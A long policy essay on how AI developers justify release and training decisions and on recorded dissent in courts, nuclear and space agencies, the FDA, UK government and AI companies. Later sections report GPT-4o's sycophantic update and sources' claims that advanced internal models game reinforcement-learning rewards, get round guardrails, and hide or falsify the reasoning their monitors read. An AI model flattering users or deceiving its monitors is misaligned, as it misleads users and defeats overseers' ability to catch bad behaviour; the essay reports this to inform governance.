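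The author agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but expects that in practice they would publish bad safety cases, and that pointing out the flaws would not lead anyone to take strong action. A possible compromise is to include a safety case in the risk report, where reviewers can criticise it, and to expect the developer to admit when it can no longer make a convincing one.

To justify a decision, a developer needs to publish both the evidence, including any doubts about it, and the reasons for its conclusion. Suppose a committee recommended release by five votes to two. If the company published the clean test results and the doubts about them but not why it went ahead, it would not have justified the release. A safety case that left out the doubts would be no better, because readers would not see the evidence against the release.

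Anthropic already mixes the two forms, since it calls its documents risk reports but has to reach a conclusion in them. For the industry, it recommends something much closer to a safety case. It writes that at each threshold a developer "should make a strong argument" that its systems will not lead to the catastrophe in question. Anthropic does not promise to meet all of these recommendations if its rivals do not.

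OpenAI based its guidelines for frontier training, published on 28 September 2026, on the safety case. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), describes how the process is meant to work. The training team writes a safety case covering how it trains the model to behave, isolates it from other systems and monitors it during the run. Another employee then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team must respond. The senior reviewers are a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that depends on it.

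The dissenting report is a sensible answer to the concern in the essay about researchers who argue only for safety, but the public might not see it. As Bu describes the guidelines, the safety case goes to internal overseers, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, and auditors get enough access to check it. OpenAI commits to publishing its findings after investigating a serious case of misalignment. Outsiders might therefore not learn how the company justified a training run until something had gone wrong.

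### Four questions to ask of a justification

A reader can test a published justification by asking four questions.

1. What options did the developer consider, including waiting?
2. What is the strongest evidence against its choice, and how does it answer that evidence?
3. What rule did it apply?
4. What would change the decision?

The first question matters because a developer, unlike a court, can usually put off deciding. The second is the *State Farm* standard for US agencies, and the third comes from Schauer's point that a general reason commits the person who gives it. The fourth helps prevent rationalisation, because saying beforehand which facts would prove a reason wrong is much harder than finding a reason that fits facts already known.

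Three decisions from 2026 make good test cases. OpenAI explained its August training pause in *Pacing model development* and its September decision to release Astra in *Path to Astra*. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise that, whatever its rivals did, it would reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level. It defends the change in the introduction to its policy.

Anthropic answers the question about options best. It compares the old rule with the new one and describes what it fears would happen under the old one. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. When OpenAI released Astra, it had to choose how much of the model's cyber ability to offer. Axios reported that the company acknowledged its limits would also block some legitimate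 work on fixing security flaws. In the August post, OpenAI explained that it was using smaller training runs to check its safeguards before the largest one, but it did not say why the pause for models nearing deployment lasted two weeks rather than one or six.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing contrary evidence in the form of Astra's refusal rate. Readers can work out from it that about one in twelve of the trick requests got past this safeguard. That is an improvement on an earlier model, but it may still not be good enough, because Astra is more dangerous and could do more harm even if it fails less often.

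OpenAI was less open about the August pause, referring in its official post to "signals we are seeing from upcoming model progress" without saying what they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was blunter with the journalist Alex Heath, who reported that OpenAI was slowing down because its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who quotes the exchange, thinks the misalignment may have been the main reason for the company's strong reaction. People who read only the official post would not have learned of it, though it may be the best argument for a longer pause.

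Anthropic admits that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. Another weakness of its argument is that every developer can use it, and if they all do, nobody pauses. The company partly answers this by calling it a collective action problem and saying that outside bodies should probably judge every developer's safety arguments.

In the Astra decision, OpenAI applied its framework's rule that a Critical model needs stronger safeguards. On 7 August it also appealed to something like precedent, saying it was applying the same principle as in June 2025, when its models were approaching a threshold for biology. But it did not say how strong the safeguards had to be. The rules in the August post are more exact. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitoring system raises its highest alert,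 staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the activity. These rules will make future decisions easier to check, but they do not explain how OpenAI decided when to end the pause.

The companies differ most on the last question. In an appendix to its policy, Anthropic names circumstances in which it would delay. If it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its rivals at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic judges for itself whether these conditions apply, but outsiders can at least argue that they do. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that its largest run would stay on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", but did not say how much more. The run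 restarted ten days later, and readers had no published standard to check the restart against.

Even a risk report that met every requirement of section 3.3 would not fully pass this test. It would contain plenty of evidence for and against, but Anthropic does not have to compare releasing a model with waiting or say what finding would reverse its conclusion.

### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a full justification. Developers that sign it must send a model report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, before putting a model with systemic risk on the market. Under the heading "reasons for proceeding", they must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and what safety margins they have allowed. They must also name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold,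 which answers the fourth question. Finally, they must describe how they reached the decision and whether outsiders contributed. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

The most demanding of these legal duties to give reasons produces a document that the public normally cannot read, because the full model report goes only to the regulator. The code calls for developers to publish a summary only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

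California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is more public and less demanding. A large developer must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the part that outside evaluators played. A developer can meet those duties by describing its tests. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish a justification within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This may deter deliberate rationalisation. Developers send summaries of the risks from internal use of their models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public.

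The duty to justify changes may have less effect than it seems, because developers can use one document to comply with the law and another to guide their decisions. Anthropic deals with SB 53's definitions in "separate compliance frameworks", and OpenAI has its Frontier Governance Framework. A company could change its main safety policy without changing its compliance document, and perhaps owe the public no justification.

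Decisions about unreleased models are also harder to regulate by law. The processes in the Frontier Governance Framework apply to OpenAI's externally deployed models, and to its internal ones only in some cases. When the company slowed its work on Astra in August, it told the US government voluntarily, according to a White House official in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

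From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Neither duty requires a company to explain why it released a particular model.

### A justification for the five-to-two decision

The developer in the invented example could answer all four questions in about 250 words. The statement below, also invented, addresses the two dissenters' argument without revealing that anyone dissented, since a company can publish its reasons while keeping the vote private.

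> We are releasing the model to all customers today. We also considered offering it to 100 vetted organisations first, and testing it for another six weeks. Our framework allows a general release without extra safeguards only if expert testing rules out the dangerous capability. Our testers worked for three weeks with every tool we think a skilled attacker would have, and found no sign of the capability. The best argument against release is that three weeks is too short, because users will have much longer. Testers once needed five weeks to bring out a hidden capability in one of our models. They did it by retraining the model on expert examples, so this time they used that method from the first day. Their results stopped changing on day twelve, and we expect six more weeks would tell us little. A limited release would guard against a capability we believe the model lacks, and would keep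 the model from small organisations that need it. We think a competitor will launch a similar model soon. This made us want to decide quickly, but we gave it no weight in judging whether the model is safe. An outside evaluator will go on testing for three months and publish what it finds. If the evaluator brings out the capability, we will restrict the model to vetted organisations within a day. We will not use this reasoning to release a later model whose results are still changing when testing ends.

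The two dissenters could still reply that results sometimes stop changing because the testers have run out of ideas.

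## Recorded dissent in courts, agencies and companies

The two dissenters in the example can answer the company's statement, but they have nowhere to record their answer. They could do so in a recorded dissent, which is written by someone with a recognised role in the decision and kept with the decision. A developer could record every dissent this way without publishing any of them.

### What counts as a recorded dissent

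An objection raised in a meeting does not count as recorded dissent, because people forget it and whoever writes the minutes may leave it out. An email is written down, but if it stays in its author's sent folder, a director who reviews the release a year later will not find it.

An outside reviewer may criticise a decision in detail but has no part in making it, and so cannot be on the losing side as a committee member can. A whistleblower reports danger or wrongdoing to someone with the power to investigate, often outside the organisation. A dissenter may think that colleagues behaved properly but judged badly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian reactors, treats dissent and whistleblowing separately. Under its directive on differing opinions, employees keep the right to take a safety concern to the agency's Inspector General or to Congress, whether or not they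 use the internal procedure.

A recorded dissent may itself be leaked. Resigning can send a stronger signal than any memo, but people often resign without giving reasons, and the organisation then has one fewer sceptic when it makes its next decision.

Most workplace disagreement is too minor to record formally. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a set of training slides, separates a dissent from remarks such as "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it." A dissent needed a sound rationale and an issue important enough for higher management to review. The person also had to ask specifically for NASA to record and resolve it. This last requirement is useful because it keeps managers from confusing serious objections with passing comments.

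### How courts handle disagreement

In *The Role of Dissenting Opinions*, a lecture she gave while on the US Supreme Court, Ginsburg (2007) described three ways courts handle disagreement among judges. In the British tradition, each appeal judge wrote a separate opinion, and readers had to read them together to work out what the court had decided. The early US Supreme Court worked the same way. John Marshall, chief justice from 1801 to 1835, replaced this with a single opinion for the court, which he generally wrote himself, but his colleagues kept the right to write separately. Courts in the civil-law tradition of continental Europe issue one judgment with no named author and do not disclose whether any judge disagreed. French courts and the EU's Court of Justice follow this practice without exception.

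Since the early 1970s, judges of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court have been able to attach a dissent to a judgment, and the court may also state the vote count. Germany's other courts still keep their votes secret. The European Court of Human Rights also publishes signed dissents, so the practice is not limited to common-law courts.

One argument for keeping disagreement secret is that a united court has more authority. All nine justices signed the opinion in *Brown v. Board of Education*, and Ginsburg thought this gave it extra weight. She also followed the advice of an earlier justice, Louis Brandeis, that in most matters it is more important to settle the law than to settle it correctly. Even Bumatay (2024), a US appeals judge who had written more than 50 dissents in a few years, wondered in *The Value of Dissent* whether he was helping to shape the law or adding to the country's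 divisions.

Another argument for secret votes is that they protect judges' independence. Judges of the EU's Court of Justice serve six-year terms, and their national governments decide whether to renew them. If votes are secret, a government cannot punish its judge for ruling against it. Ginsburg made a related point about career judges, who join the courts soon after university and generally depend on senior judges for promotion. American federal judges have life tenure, so signing a dissent shows their independence without threatening it.

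Employees of an AI developer are more like career judges than Supreme Court justices, because their pay and promotion depend on the people they would be contradicting. The case for keeping dissenters' names secret is therefore stronger for them. A developer could use the German arrangement as a middle course, in which a court can reveal that a decision was close without anyone having to sign a dissent.

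The arguments for publishing dissents are that judges should be candid about disagreement and that somebody may later correct the majority's mistake. Ginsburg recalled Chief Justice Hughes's description of a dissent as an appeal "to the intelligence of a future day". Her classic example was *Dred Scott* (1857), in which the Supreme Court held that Black Americans descended from slaves could never be citizens. Justice Curtis dissented, pointing out that Black people had been citizens of at least five states when the country was founded. He was right, but overturning the ruling took a civil war and a constitutional amendment, so the case is weak evidence that dissents correct mistakes.

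Ginsburg's own dissent in the *Ledbetter* case is better evidence. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that a woman had sued too late over years of unequal pay, and Ginsburg wrote that Congress could correct the ruling. Congress changed the law in January 2009. A dissenter at an AI developer would also need a reader with the power to act, such as a board or a regulator.

Dissents can also affect a decision before the court issues it. Ginsburg said that her majority opinion ordering the Virginia Military Institute to admit women was much better than her first draft because she had to answer Justice Scalia's dissent. She once wrote a dissent for herself and one colleague that won over enough of the other justices to become the opinion of the Court. Brandeis would withdraw a dissent if the majority improved its opinion enough. A count of published dissents therefore misses some disagreements that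 changed the Court's opinions.

Ginsburg was a committed dissenter reporting her own experience, and she may have remembered the successes best. Still, the mechanism is believable, and it requires only that colleagues read the dissent and feel obliged to address it.

Dissent is common on her court, yet people kept obeying its rulings. In the term that ended in 2007, the justices agreed on a single opinion in only a quarter of their cases and decided a third by a bare majority of five.

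### Procedures for engineers

The NRC has separate formal procedures for dissent from draft documents and from established positions. While a document is a draft, an employee who helped to write or review it can refuse to concur and explain why. This can cover many people. Ten inspectors and supervisors reviewed one draft inspection report on the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #194*. Once the agency has an established position, employees and contractors can challenge it by filing a "differing professional opinion".

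Managers have to consider both kinds of objection. In its directive on differing professional opinions, revised in 2004, the NRC (1999) promised an impartial review by knowledgeable people independent of the dispute. It also promised to tell dissenters how their case was progressing, protect them from retaliation and recognize them if their dissent made a significant contribution. A dissenter who loses can appeal.

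The NRC has published some of these files, though slowly. Its *DPO-2008-001* (2010) contains the papers on a challenge to how the agency was closing a long-running safety issue, the danger that debris could block a reactor's emergency cooling after a pipe broke. Judging by its number, the dissent dates from 2008. The appeal was under way in the summer of 2009, and the agency released the file in June 2010. At that pace, an AI developer would publish a dissent about a model only after replacing the model.

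Staff rarely use the procedures. The agency has several thousand people, but they filed at most 25 non-concurrences in any year from 2007 to 2019. The low number might mean that informal discussion settles most disputes, or that staff expect trouble if they file. The NRC forbids reprisals, but when it reviewed the whole programme, it collected concerns and suggestions and drafted recommendations to address the most common complaints.

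The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, recommended handling differing professional opinions faster, adding ways to resolve them without escalation, and matching each reply to the safety significance of the issue. The last recommendation would suit AI developers, who could answer a complaint about one test in a paragraph and reserve a full review for a complaint about the whole release.

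NASA strengthened its protection of dissent after the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had asked for pictures of possible damage to the wing, but managers refused. NASA (2013) traces its rules on dissent to the accident investigation board's findings. The agency renamed its dissent procedure "Formal Dissent" in 2020.

*Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) describes how formal dissent works at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Anyone, however junior, may file a dissent after a decision that they believe is against NASA's interests and important enough for higher management to review. They file it through a technical authority, a senior specialist in engineering, safety or medicine. These specialists have their own chain of command, and the engineering and safety chains have funding separate from the project's,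 so a project manager with a launch date to meet does not control the people who handle the dissent.

The two sides first agree on the specific points in dispute, and each sets out the risks and effects of the decision as it sees them. A manager then decides. A dissenter who is still not satisfied can appeal one level at a time, up to the head of NASA. The technical authority must make sure the result is documented, but none of these steps involves publication.

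NASA bans retribution against dissenters, and its older slides refer to numerous cases in which a dissent led to changes, though the agency has an obvious interest in advertising such cases to its staff. Even though NASA encourages dissent, people there seem to prefer grumbling to filing a formal dissent. Hyde and colleagues complain of "churn", unresolved disagreement that delays and distracts a project. Most often, they see a strong disagreement drag on after a manager has accepted a risk, because nobody has filed a formal dissent to force a resolution.

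### The dispute over eteplirsen

In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved eteplirsen against the advice of the staff who reviewed it. The drug treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that gradually disables boys and kills many of them as young men. Patients' muscles make almost none of a protein called dystrophin. The FDA could grant accelerated approval if the drug's effect on dystrophin was "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. In the one study that both sides accepted as sound, 48 weeks of treatment raised dystrophin in 12 boys by an average of 0.2% to 0.3% of the normal level.

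Janet Woodcock, the director of the FDA's drug centre, judged this was enough. Ellis Unger, whose office would normally have made the decision, thought it was nowhere near enough, and the review team unanimously agreed with him. An outside advisory committee had voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval before the results of that study were available. In July, Unger appealed to the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf.

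In *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*, Borio (2016), the FDA's acting chief scientist, reported to Califf on the appeal. The board she chaired found that Unger had had a proper chance to make his case and that the drug centre had looked at all the relevant evidence. The board could consider only those two questions, but Unger was asking for a ruling on the science. The drug centre's own procedure for scientific disputes ended with a decision by Woodcock, so she and Unger had agreed that using it would be pointless. The board wrote that only Woodcock had reviewed Unger's scientific argument, and that she "resolved the conflict in her own favor".

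The board therefore urged Califf to review the science himself or appoint a panel of experts. Borio added her own opinion that the data did not support approval. According to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*, Califf deferred to Woodcock in September. He found adequate evidence in the record to support her conclusion and said he had no technical expertise beyond that of the people already involved. He also believed that career scientists, rather than political appointees like himself, should make decisions about drugs. That principle is respectable, but it meant Unger was appealing to someone who did not think he should overrule the decision.

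The board also worried that Woodcock had discouraged debate. She told the review team in early May that she intended to approve the drug, before she had seen even their draft reviews. When she circulated her draft reasons in July, only three people commented, and only one criticised her conclusions in any detail. One reviewer who knew the relevant research well told the board that commenting had seemed pointless. The board said Unger got a hearing through his perseverance and "perhaps dint of personality", but a dissent procedure should also work for less persistent reviewers.

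US law requires the FDA to publish a file on each new active ingredient it approves. The file must cover disagreements within the review team and how the agency resolved them. It names employees who took part in the decision only if they consent, so senior officials can appear by name while a reviewer remains anonymous. The law makes disagreement public without forcing every dissenter to be named, which addresses the worry about attribution.

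The file also contains facts that a standard justification would probably have omitted. Woodcock told the board that the drug's maker, Sarepta, "needed to be capitalized", and warned that without approval the company could not afford to keep studying eteplirsen and similar drugs. BioPharma Dive reported that Califf addressed this remark specifically and concluded that she had not given in to outside pressure, a conclusion readers can dispute because the file includes her words.

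None of this changed the outcome. Unger had feared that the approval would set a precedent, and in 2019 the FDA approved another Sarepta drug on the same kind of evidence. Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta's Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs* reports that Unger resisted that approval too. The agency first rejected the drug, but Peter Stein, a more senior official, upheld the company's appeal. Stein also criticised Sarepta for being slow to run the trial meant to confirm that eteplirsen worked.

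Unger was still running his office three years after the appeal, which suggests that the FDA did not punish him. Califf said in November 2016 that the two sides were still working together. However, the anonymous reviewer told the board that at least two members of the team had left or were leaving, after both the internal process and the pressure from outside. Their departures are not evidence of retaliation, but they show that an agency can lose dissenters over a dispute even when nobody retaliates.

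### When a minister has to overrule an official in writing

In the United Kingdom, some officials have a duty to object. Each government department has an accounting officer, normally its most senior civil servant, who answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. Under HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the accounting officer tests proposals against four standards:

- regularity, or whether the department has the legal power and the budget
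- propriety, or whether the proposal meets high standards of public conduct
- value for money
- feasibility

If a proposal fails any of these and nobody can fix it, the accounting officer must ask the minister for a written direction to go ahead. Once the minister gives the direction, the officer has to carry it out "without further ado". The officer promptly sends the papers to the parliamentary committees concerned and to the head of the National Audit Office, and arranges for the government to publish both the request and the direction. If the public interest requires secrecy, the committees still receive the papers, with an estimate of when they can be published.

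An exchange from February 2026 shows how short the documents can be. The Prime Minister wanted to pay the departing Cabinet Secretary, Chris Wormald, more than his contract required. Little (2026), the accounting officer, wrote that the payment was regular and feasible, but that she could not conclude whether it was good value. She also needed the Prime Minister to authorise it because of a possible conflict of interest. The Cabinet Office (2026) published her letter, of about a page, the same day, with his reply and reasons. Little stated which tests she could not certify and left the decision to the Prime Minister, without arguing that the payment was wrong. A safety adviser with inconclusive test results could do the same.

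Ministers rarely need to give directions in ordinary years. Durrant, in *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit*, counted 19 in 2020, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, compared with fewer than three a year before that. Since 2011 the government's default has been to publish directions, but its official collection, *Ministerial Directions*, has none from before 2015, and some of the 2020 directions were published months late. Durrant also observed that ministers who are warned they would have to sign a direction normally choose another option, so that prospect may matter more than the directions themselves.

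A member of Parliament asked whether the government had issued any secret directions since July 2024, and the Treasury answered in March 2026 that it does not publish that information (Parallel Parliament, *Ministerial Powers*, 2026). An exception for confidential cases is reasonable, but the public cannot tell how often the government uses it. A developer that kept some dissents secret could at least publish how many it withheld.

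The procedure also protects the official. Peter Riddell, then chief executive of the Institute for Government, told Civil Service World that permanent secretaries want a direction as "protection for them" when they appear before a parliamentary committee. Because the rules oblige the accounting officer to object, a minister has less reason to see the objection as disloyal. American regulators and NASA mostly allow dissent and promise not to punish it, but a duty to object may work better for people who would rather not volunteer their disagreement.

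### Directors who resign over a disagreement

Companies have no general duty to record dissent, but US securities law requires some of them to disclose a disagreement that leads a director to leave. A company that reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must announce a director's departure on a public form, the 8-K, within four business days. If the director resigned or refused to stand for re-election because of a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, Item 5.02 of the form requires the company to describe the disagreement and file any letter the director wrote about it. The company must also show the director its account and publish any reply.

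The company decides how to describe a director's departure, which is the weak point of the disclosure requirement. In May 2006 Tom Perkins resigned from the board of Hewlett-Packard over its investigation of boardroom leaks. The company announced his resignation without giving the reason, because it took his quarrel to be with the chairman and not with the company. In 2007 the SEC found that Hewlett-Packard should have disclosed the disagreement, and the company settled without admitting or denying the finding. By then the investigation had become a national scandal, largely because Perkins himself had pressed for disclosure.

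Filings of this kind are rare, partly because a director can avoid one by giving another reason for leaving. The rule applies only when a director leaves, so it creates no public record of dissent by a director who votes no and stays. It also doesn't cover employees. If the head of a safety team resigned over the release of a dangerous model, Item 5.02 would not require the company to explain the disagreement.

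### The two dissenters as a test

The two people who voted against release in the invented example sit on the committee, so their written objection would clearly count. If all seven members had voted for release and the objectors were the two staff who designed the tests and wrote up the results, those staff would still have a recognised part in the decision, because the committee relied on their work. The NRC would let people in that position refuse to concur. An engineer who works on the billing system and first hears about the release in a staff newsletter has no such part. NASA would let him file an objection anyway, and he might be right, but outsiders would learn less from it about how the company reached its decision.

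Before making a safety decision, a developer would need to list the people who have a recognised role in it. Otherwise, after reading an awkward memo, it could claim that the writer never had such a role.

The dissenting reports in OpenAI's September guidelines for training runs are harder to classify. Their assigned authors have a recognised part in the decision, but someone told to argue against a run may privately think it should go ahead. Such a report is a recorded dissent only if its author disagrees with the decision. Readers would need to know whether the author disagrees, since an assigned critic will always find some objection.

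The British procedure would not help the two committee members, because they lost the vote and nobody overruled the committee. It would fit if OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found a model's safeguards inadequate and the chief executive wanted to release the model anyway. A rule like the Treasury's would make the chief executive put the instruction to release it in writing, with reasons, and send it to the board.

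A right to an answer before release would probably help the two who lost the vote more than publication afterwards. They suspect that the testers ran out of ideas, so they could ask for a new team to spend a week looking for the capability. The majority would then have to explain why new testers would do no better, or let them try. A week's delay would do little harm, and if the new team found the capability, the company would learn of it before thousands of users did. If the company only published the objection on release day, outsiders could see its merit, but the model would already be in use.

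Someone who has not already decided must answer, or the two will be in Unger's position. The chief executive has sided with the majority, so at OpenAI the natural choice would be the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can already review decisions. It would need the power to judge the technical argument, not just whether the two had a chance to speak.

Even if the company answers the objection internally, its board could accept a poor answer without anyone noticing, because the members are busy and depend on the company for most of their information. If the company published the objection together with the reply, an outside evaluator could see that nobody had tried using a fresh team and offer to serve as one.

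## How disagreement inside AI developers becomes known

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has promised to publish internal objections along with the company's replies. Employees who disagree with a safety decision can use several official channels, but each leads to managers, directors or government officials. The public usually hears about such disagreements from people who resign, talk to reporters or lose their jobs.

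### The official channels

When Anthropic asks staff to criticise a draft risk report, it asks them to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. An employee could object, for example, that the tests were too short. The company may use the feedback to improve the report, but readers of the published version can't see which objections changed the text and which the drafters rejected.

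Anthropic staff who think the company has broken the policy can use a separate process. They can report anonymously or by name to a choice of recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, document its findings and protect the person from retaliation. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports, including those the company could not substantiate. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board, but telling the public is optional.

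This process would suit someone who caught the company skipping a required test. The two dissenters have no such complaint, because nobody broke a rule by testing for three weeks. Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the reviewer could confirm that the company asked for feedback without considering whether it answered the feedback well.

Anthropic also restricts its use of non-disparagement agreements, in which a person promises not to criticise the company. It won't impose terms that could discourage employees, former employees or job candidates from publicly raising safety concerns, and anyone who signs a non-disparagement clause may disclose that it exists. If the clause were secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee was silent because she was content or because she had promised not to criticise the company. But the freedom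 to criticise doesn't extend to revealing confidential material, so a former employee could probably call a release reckless but not describe the test results that convinced her.

OpenAI has similar protections. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect employees who raise concerns in good faith and requires managers to pass issues on promptly. Staff have also had an anonymous hotline since April 2024. OpenAI sends reports of possible violations to its compliance, legal, employee-relations and security teams, and tells employees that they have the right to go to government agencies. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework directs staff to the same policy if they have concerns about how the company is implementing the framework, so they could complain about short tests, though they would be using a system that OpenAI built mainly for misconduct.

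AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, noted that OpenAI had expanded the policy from three pages to 13, adding definitions and country-specific rules. It still advises employees to consult a lawyer rather than rely on a company's commitments alone. This advice seems right, since the company both writes the policy and judges complaints under it.

Google DeepMind's staff can raise concerns through its parent company, Google, whose code of conduct forbids retaliation and offers a helpline that accepts anonymous reports. The February 2025 version of DeepMind's safety framework had no separate route for a researcher who disagreed with a launch.

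California's SB 53 gives some of these promises legal force. Companies may not punish employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The employees need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

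The two dissenters probably hold jobs that SB 53 covers, but their opinion that testing should have lasted longer may not count as evidence of a specific and substantial danger. The law also would not protect them if they went to a newspaper. It therefore helps people who bring a grave warning to the authorities, but those with ordinary professional disagreements depend on the company's goodwill.

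### A dismissal without reasons, and a letter

A disagreement between OpenAI's board and its chief executive, Sam Altman, became public on 17 November 2023, when the board dismissed him with almost no explanation. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors but gave no examples. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman had his job back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

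OpenAI then hired a law firm to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about the safety of its products, but it kept the full report private. Two months later Helen Toner, a former director, said in a podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. More details came out in 2025, when Ilya Sutskever, another former director, testified in a lawsuit.

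Toner's account and the company's summary are hard to reconcile, and readers who have seen only the summary can't check it against the investigators' evidence. The delay in explaining the decision did more damage, because employees had to decide within days whether to back Altman without hearing the case against him. The public heard some of the directors' reasons only after they could no longer affect the outcome. The directors had a recognised role and full legal power, so nothing about their position stopped them from writing down their reasons.

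In June 2024, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them withheld their names. A few weeks earlier, Vox had reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report.

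The signatories asked companies for four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risk
- an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- a culture that allows open criticism
- no retaliation against employees who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

Anthropic's current policy and SB 53 largely meet the requests for an anonymous channel and a limit on non-disparagement agreements. Neither meets the last request, the only one that would protect someone who takes confidential material to the press.

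The letter contained little about any particular safety decision, but news of it reached two members of the US Congress. Warren and Trahan cited the New York Times report on the insiders' warning when they wrote to Altman about safety at OpenAI.

### When OpenAI described its own mistake

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and on 2 May it published an account of what had gone wrong.

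OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the new version, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The launch process included no specific test for sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against the test and trial results. It went with the results and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to give testers' impressions more weight and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

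In a few paragraphs, OpenAI explained what its testers had objected to, what evidence there was against the objection, and why the company had overruled them. A published dissent would give readers much the same information. OpenAI did not disclose how many testers had doubts, how strongly they had expressed them, or whether anyone had responded.

OpenAI also published its testers' doubts only after they had proved justified. Testers probably have misgivings about some models that then cause no trouble, and a company has no reason to write about those. Without seeing these false alarms, readers can't easily know what to learn from the case. If the testers had felt uneasy before every launch, their unease about this one was weak evidence of a problem, but if they had never complained before, OpenAI should have taken the complaint very seriously.

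### A resignation, a petition and unnamed sources

Resigning in public is the easiest way to attract attention. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years and explained why on social media, writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reported that 100 million people saw his posts and that a senior colleague publicly agreed with him.

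No risk report is likely to have that many readers. But Coxon's main warning was about building AI at all, so it does little to help someone judge whether Anthropic should have released a particular model. A formal dissent procedure might not have helped him, because the company doesn't vote on whether to build AI.

Unlike a resignation, a petition can show how many people share a view. At OpenAI, 394 employees signed one called Pacing the Frontier. It is still unclear how many of their colleagues disagreed, had no opinion or were afraid to sign.

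The disagreement reported in November 2026 concerned safety decisions more directly. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with debates at the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some employees think researchers will solve the problem, while others think the companies should stop training new models entirely. People inside and outside the companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

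The sources gave technical reasons for their fears. As models become more capable, they get better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, including by getting around safety guardrails. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Several employees also said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared that their leaders would put profit first.

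An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered the argument more directly, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. It said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

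Anthropic has a good point about internal use. A model that can deceive its monitors may also do so inside the company, where it could have access to valuable code and other models. OpenAI's new requirements may also be a serious response, but a promise that releases could slow down doesn't address the concerns of employees who think some models should never be released. Neither statement indicated how many of the people who advise on releases share these fears.

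More than two dozen sources is a lot for a news story but a small fraction of the two companies' thousands of employees, and some of the sources may not work at either company. Readers can't tell how many of the sources had seen the test results or whether they were all worried about the same model. "Many employees" could mean most of the safety researchers or a vocal minority. The story is good evidence of a serious disagreement, but it doesn't show which side has the better case.

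### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

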